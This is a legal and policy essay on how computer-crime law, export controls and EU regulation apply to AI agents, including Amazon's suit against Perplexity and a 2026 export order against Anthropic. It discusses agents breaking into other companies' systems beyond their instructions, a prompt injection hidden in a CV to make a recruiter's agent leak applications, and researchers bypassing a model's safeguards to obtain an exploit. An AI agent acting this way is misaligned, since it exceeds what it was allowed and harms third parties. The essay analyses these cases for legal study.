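Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI agents weren't welcome. It also wanted Perplexity's Assistant to identify itself, which would have made the Assistant easy to block, but Perplexity declined. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law.

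Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that combined users' accounts on several social networks. Facebook users had given it permission to use their accounts, but a federal appeals court held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney followed that case and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the judge found "strong evidence" of a violation. In her view, the shopper's permission couldn't replace Amazon's.

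The order had little practical effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it during the appeal. The court cancelled it on 4 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously considered how the CFAA applies to such agents.

The three judges decided that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, and they didn't decide whether the shopper's permission or Amazon's refusal mattered more. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The shopper, not Perplexity, therefore accessed Amazon, using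 the Assistant. The California claim failed for the same reason, even though that law defines access more broadly.

The route the data took was important. Perplexity pointed out in its brief that Amazon's own expert had found no direct requests from Perplexity's servers to Amazon (PPC Land, *Perplexity fights back*). Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the judges didn't think receiving screenshots and returning instructions amounted to entering Amazon's servers.

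The judges also worried that if using an agent against a website owner's wishes were hacking, millions of shoppers might commit a crime by asking software to buy toothpaste. American courts generally read ambiguous criminal statutes in favour of the accused, and the Ninth Circuit relied partly on this principle.

### The dispute after the appeal

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was inconsistent with how Perplexity's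 own servers behaved. If Amazon could prove that those servers had contacted its store directly, the main reason for the August ruling would no longer apply.

The August ruling was about a temporary order, so the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open other claims against Perplexity and confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still set terms for its own users.

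Ignoring those terms can be costly. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, which collected public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit rejected LinkedIn's hacking argument, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. Perplexity's position is different because it argues that Amazon's conditions bind only Amazon's customers. If that is right, Amazon may have a better contract claim against those customers than against Perplexity.

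The shoppers' criminal liability is also uncertain. They are now the ones accessing Amazon, which has forbidden them to use an agent to do it. Under *Van Buren*, authorisation depends on whether the relevant part of a computer is open or closed to a person, but the Supreme Court didn't decide whether a written rule is enough to close it or a technical barrier is needed. The Ninth Circuit's concern for shoppers suggests that prosecuting them for using an agent would be difficult, and Justice Department policy generally discourages charges based only on violations of a website's terms.

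A technical block might change this. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Constantin quotes Meta as saying that Muse "has no visibility" into passwords. If an agent disguised itself to get past such a block, Amazon could argue that the access was unauthorised. That argument remains untested for an agent acting on a customer's own account.

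Where the agent runs also matters. OpenClaw usually runs on its owner's computer, so the owner would probably be the one accessing a website, as with Comet. An agent that runs on a company's servers and contacts the website from there looks more like Power Ventures. Customers might not notice this difference, so it is an odd basis for deciding who has committed an offence, but it follows from a statute about entry into computers that was written long before such agents existed.

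In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that website owners need the power to keep out hostile visitors, but may claim too much of it. If every written restriction had legal force, people could face serious liability for visiting a website without checking its terms. The Council of Europe's report on the Budapest Convention discusses a similar case, explaining that the convention's computer-fraud offence isn't meant to cover price-comparison bots, even ones that a website hasn't authorised. The report doesn't bind American courts, and this passage concerns fraud rather than access, but it shows that the problem of shopping agents isn't entirely new.

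### When an agent exceeds its instructions

The Ninth Circuit's description of an agent as a tool makes some cases easy. A thief who tells an agent to steal a database is as responsible for the theft as if they had typed every command. For the offence of impairing a computer, UK law explicitly treats causing an act as doing it. Responsibility is much harder to assign if nobody asked for the harmful act.

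Suppose the administrator in the earlier example asks an agent to fix the backup, and the agent breaks into the storage supplier's computer to do it. Who is likely to be criminally liable depends on what each person knew.

| Person | Likely position | How certain this is |
|---|---|---|
| User who told the agent to break in | Guilty | Settled for software in general |
| User who asked only for a repair | Not guilty, because the user didn't intend to enter the supplier's computer | Follows from the usual tests, but with few cases on agents |
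| User who saw the break-in and told the agent to continue | Probably guilty from that point | Strong argument |
| User who approved the agent's requests without reading them | Depends on the country and on what the user suspected | Untested |
| Outsider who hid the instruction in a file | Probably guilty | Argued by analogy |
| Developer who knew that the agent sometimes oversteps | Probably not guilty of hacking | Untested |

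The careless user is the hardest case. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, British prosecutors must prove that a person knew the access was unauthorised, so carelessness isn't enough. The CFAA covers damage caused recklessly or even by accident, but only if the person first accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation. The user who wanted a working backup may not have intended any unauthorised access.

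American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if a person believed something was very probably true and took steps to avoid finding out. A user who suspected that the agent was breaking into other companies and switched off its logs might meet that test. A user who only clicked "approve" dozens of times in one morning probably wouldn't.

Other countries may define intent differently, because the Budapest Convention leaves the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law. In Germany, intent can include foreseeing a result as possible and accepting it. A prosecutor there could argue that a user who had seen an agent break into a supplier's computer twice, and then ran it again unchanged, had accepted a third break-in. The user could reply that they had sincerely trusted the agent not to break in again, which would be negligence rather than intent.

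Prompt injection raises a different difficulty because, according to the Council of Europe, merely sending an email or file to a computer isn't "access". A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV has only sent a file, but wants the recruiter's agent to open other people's applications and send them out. UK law fits this fairly well, because section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain unauthorised access to data. In countries with a narrower definition, prosecutors might have to argue that the applicant accessed the data through the agent, much as a person can commit theft by tricking a courier into collecting someone else's parcel.

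### Companies and developers

Article 12 of the Budapest Convention requires countries to make companies liable for some crimes that poor supervision made possible. It applies only if a natural person acting under the company's authority commits the offence for the company's benefit. An AI agent isn't a natural person, so if a company lets one run unattended and no employee had the necessary intent, there may be no offence for which the company could be liable.

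The same gap could matter when a developer's own agents break into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A prosecutor would need to identify someone who intended the intrusion, or who knew about it and let it continue. Anthropic's description of a model's behaviour as "recklessness" wouldn't help, because the model can't be a defendant and its tendencies aren't its developer's state of mind.

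Convicting an engineer for an intrusion they neither wanted nor expected would be harsh. But the victim still has servers to repair, and companies could have too little reason to supervise their agents if nobody were responsible for unintended harm. Civil law can fill part of this gap. The victim could argue that the company was negligent, for example because it left out an available safeguard or ignored earlier warnings, without having to prove that anyone wanted the break-in. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its Assistant's actions in such a claim.

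## Export controls and AI regulation

Criminal law mostly deals with people who have already done something wrong. Export controls and product rules apply earlier, when a company ships a tool and nobody knows yet what its buyers will do with it. Regulators therefore consider what the product can do, what the buyer will use it for, who the buyer is, and how safely the maker built it. Most rules combine at least two of these tests.

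| Rule | Main test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement's entries on intrusion software | Design | In force through members' own laws |
| EU Dual-Use Regulation | Design and end use | In force since September 2021 |
| US rule on cybersecurity items | Design, end use and end user | In force since March 2022 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Capability, then safety measures | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
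| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Safety of the product | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |

### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on exports of conventional weapons and dual-use goods. The members agree on a list of controlled items, and each country enforces it through its own licensing laws. In 2013 they added entries on "intrusion software". The definition covers programs specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. The program must also either extract or change data, or make another program run instructions from outside. Spyware usually meets this definition, and so do many exploits.

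The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement put export controls on the systems that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and on the technology for developing it. They didn't control the software itself, so a traveller with an infected laptop doesn't need a licence to cross a border. The controls affected the companies that sell hacking tools to governments. According to Just Security, the exploit seller VUPEN responded by promising to supply only approved agencies in approved countries.

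The entry on technology caused most of the problems. If a researcher in Berlin emails a Californian company an explanation of a flaw in its program, with a working exploit, the email helps the company repair the flaw but also sends technology for intrusion software across a border.

When the US Commerce Department proposed adopting the entries in May 2015, it received a "deluge" of comments (Covington's *Cyber surveillance*, 2018), many warning that the rule would discourage vulnerability research. Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye complained that the definition covered even some protective products, because these also change how other programs run (Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). The department withdrew the proposal. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) raised a related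 concern for defenders who share the control software of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) to shut them down.

In December 2017, Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". This added a test of purpose to a control list based on design, though The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) describes the changes as minor. A researcher in Berlin can now send an exploit to the people responsible for fixing the program, but selling the same file to a foreign exploit broker could still require a licence.

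Katie Moussouris, a researcher who took part in the talks, wrote in The Hill that the group wanted to avoid disrupting internet defences. CyberScoop slightly overstated the exemption when it reported that researchers doing this work would no longer need a licence to share their tools. The exemption covers technology, but the software that generates or delivers intrusion software stayed on the list.

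### Asking about the buyer

The US finally adopted the controls in a rule that took effect in March 2022. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that the rule restricts exports for malicious activity or to certain countries and governments, but broadly authorises legitimate security work.

Sellers lose that broad authorisation if they know, or have reason to know, that the buyer will use the product on a system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator. For example, a Texan company that sells software for delivering exploits could probably sell it to a testing firm in France without a licence, but would need one if the firm mentioned that it wanted to get into a rival's server. The company would need a licence to sell to a Chinese government agency whatever the agency's reasons.

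The EU's Dual-Use Regulation includes the same Wassenaar entries, and the UK has kept them since leaving the EU. The EU also has a rule for unlisted products that are specially designed for covert surveillance of people. National authorities can require a licence if such a product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, and an exporter who discovers such a use must report it. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines interpret "specially designed" to mean that covert surveillance must be the main purpose of the design, though not necessarily the only one.

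These tests depend on what the seller knows, so a buyer can pass them with a good cover story. They work best when the buyer's identity is evidence of the likely use, as with a police force known for spying on journalists.

### Whether agents are on the list

The Wassenaar entries don't mention language models or agents, so the answer depends on the phrase "specially designed or modified".

The export control entries almost certainly do not cover a general-purpose agent such as OpenClaw. An intruder could use it to deliver an exploit, but its makers designed it for jobs like email and programming. A commercial attack agent that breaks into computers and then controls them is the most likely to need a licence.

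A cyber-specialised model is harder to classify. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly to write exploits, and many exploits are intrusion software, so the model might count as software modified to generate intrusion software. OpenAI could reply that the same training helps defenders find and repair flaws. The text of the entries doesn't make clear whether the model is covered.

The question may not matter while OpenAI keeps the model on its own servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, said that remote use of cloud software is not an export, provided the customer doesn't receive the technology or source code. A foreign customer who asks for an exploit receives intrusion software, which isn't controlled either, though a detailed explanation of how to develop it might be. Export licensing was designed for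 shipped products, so it is hard to apply to a service that makes products on request.

Under EU law, exports include making software available electronically to people abroad. It is less clear whether letting them use a model that stays on the provider's server also counts.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government interpreted its export control powers much more broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a 12 June letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the US, access to its Mythos or Fable models.

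As written, the order would have stopped a Canadian hospital's security team from using Fable but not an American criminal. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department cited its power to control emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown considers the requirement unprecedented because it applied to every foreign person, regardless of country or use. The firm also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS may not have had it. One of Anthropic's customers, with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the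 letter and didn't need to.

A finding about capability prompted the order, not evidence about any user. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and demonstrate an exploit for one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the comparison is the right one for a capability test, because restricting one model achieves little if an attacker can get the same exploit from another.

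Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and withdrew all the controls on 30 June. The withdrawal letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), refers to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

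Anthropic has since proposed scoring such bypasses on how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily someone could find them. Such a score would have helped officials judge whether the Amazon report was urgent.

### US rules in December 2026

The US briefly included AI models themselves on its export control list. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The government never enforced the rule, and a new rule removed models from the list on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule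 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The rule combines tests of end user and end use, but it controls chips and doesn't restrict a foreign customer's access to an American company's agent.

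Neither the June letter nor the model-weight entry applies to a general-purpose agent today. Unlisted software can still need an export licence if it is going to a sanctioned country or is intended for a prohibited military use. BIS can also still send letters to individual companies, and could try to use that power against another model.

For new models, the government relies on a voluntary arrangement. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can help select those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

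The White House finalised the arrangement in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. After the June order, a developer might well hesitate to refuse a voluntary test. Because both the threshold and the framework are secret, outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike.

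### The EU AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

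A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how developers can comply. It lists cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For cyber offence, a signatory has to:

1. Define in advance the levels of risk it would and wouldn't accept.
2. Test the model with enough effort to match what a realistic attacker could get out of it, and guard against the model hiding its abilities.
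3. Consider its propensities and its access to tools as well as its capabilities.
4. Add safeguards, and release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. Report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days of learning about it.

The code doesn't require the developer to assess each user's intent, though the safeguards may include monitoring users. The five-day limit is of little use when an intruder runs a downloaded model, since the developer may never hear about the attack.

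Training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a specialised model is. Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a small company then uses 3 × 10²³ more to make it better at hacking. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company normally takes on a provider's duties only if it used more than a third of the original compute, in this case 10²⁵ operations. It used 1%, so it normally wouldn't take on those duties. Yet further training made OpenAI's specialised models far more likely to write exploits, so a small change in compute could come with a large change in risk. The Commission can designate models on other grounds, including their autonomy and the tools they can use, but it would first have to find out about the modified version.

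These duties fall on the model's developer, because an agent's harness isn't a general-purpose model. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, and whether a system counts as high-risk depends partly on the purpose its maker states in its instructions and advertising. A maker that advertises an agent for sorting job applicants could come under these rules, but one that advertises it for managing files usually wouldn't, even if a customer used it for theft.

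### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets duties for makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, and these duties are the same whether or not a criminal plans to misuse the product. From 11 December 2027, makers will have to ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

The reporting duties already apply. A maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw, or a severe incident affecting its product's security, must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If someone had hijacked a commercial coding agent in October 2026, as happened to Cline that February, its maker would probably have had to report it, regardless of the attacker's intent.

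The secure-default requirement could be a problem for agents with default settings as permissive as OpenClaw's. A company that sells such an agent in the EU after December 2027 would have to justify those settings in its risk assessment. But the Act mainly covers products, so an agent that customers use only through a website may fall outside it.

### Guidance and a Spanish breach report

Most official documents about agents with system access are still advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand published jointly in 2026, recommends starting with low-risk tasks and warns against giving agents broad access to sensitive systems. In its notice on agent security, NIST only asked the public for information. China's industry ministry warned in February 2026 that badly configured OpenClaw installations could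 expose users to attacks and data leaks, and advised users to check their network exposure and access controls. These recommendations help an organisation limit damage whether an agent makes a mistake or an outsider hijacks it.

Since September 2021, China's regulations on software vulnerabilities have also prohibited publishing or supplying programs made specifically for exploiting flaws to harm network security. As under the Budapest Convention, much depends on how officials decide whether a program was made specifically for that purpose.

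Data protection law applies to the organisation that holds the data, whatever tool the attacker used. On 14 September 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, described the first breach report it had received of an attack apparently carried out with an AI agent. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent searched generic files for weaknesses and logged in successfully. It then looked for flaws in the application on its own and was eventually able to open invoices and change personal data.

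The AEPD had only the victim's account, which it still had to analyse. It cautioned that one report doesn't establish a trend, and that an attacker's use of a model doesn't mean it was designed for malicious activity. Under EU law, an organisation must normally report a personal data breach within 72 hours, often before anyone knows who caused it. The authority can then examine whether the organisation's security was adequate without first establishing the attacker's purpose.

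### Free, open-source agents

Export controls are designed for an exporter who sends something to a buyer. When volunteers publish an agent on a public website, there may be no sale, no customer record and no particular destination. The Wassenaar list therefore exempts software that is available without restrictions on passing it on, and US and EU rules have similar exemptions.

| Rules | Company that sells an agent | Volunteers who publish one for free |
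|---|---|---|
| Export controls on intrusion software | May need a licence if the agent is designed for attacks | Generally exempt |
| EU AI Act, model duties | Apply to the model's developer | Less paperwork for open models, but full duties if a model poses systemic risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Full duties | Exempt if non-commercial, with lighter duties for some supporting foundations |
| China's vulnerability regulations | No tools made specifically for harmful exploitation | Same prohibition |
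| EU data protection law | Applies to whoever uses the agent to process personal data | Same |

The rules for the same code depend on who supplies it and how. If a company builds a paid product on OpenClaw and sells it in the EU, the company becomes responsible for the product's security, including the parts it got for free. A foundation that supports open-source software for commercial use must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they cannot fine it under the Act.

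Supporters of an exemption can point out that an end-user test requires a known user, and a volunteer can't ask 10,000 anonymous downloaders for contracts. A licence requirement would probably end the project or move it to another country. Defenders would then lose a tool they can inspect and repair, while criminals would keep their copies. The dispute before 2017 showed how controls can reach too far, since a rule aimed at hacking companies nearly required licences for ordinary bug reports. Most of the free attack tools in Miessler's index also have no published link to a real attack.

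On the other side, making an agent free doesn't make it safer, and attackers have already used PentAGI against real organisations. Publishers can't recall an agent once it is released, and anyone can remove its safeguards. An exemption for free releases might also tempt a company to publish a dangerous model to avoid the rules on selling access. The abandoned US rule had a similar problem, because each stronger open-weight model would have raised the threshold below which closed models were exempt.

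An exemption is much easier to justify for a harness than for a highly capable model. A skilled programmer can write a basic harness in a few days, so licensing one wouldn't delay attackers much. Few organisations have the enormous resources needed to train a leading model, so regulators can find those developers and require tests before the weights are public. The AI Act does roughly this by withdrawing its open-source exemption from models with systemic risk. Its weak point is the small company that retrains a finished model for attacks.
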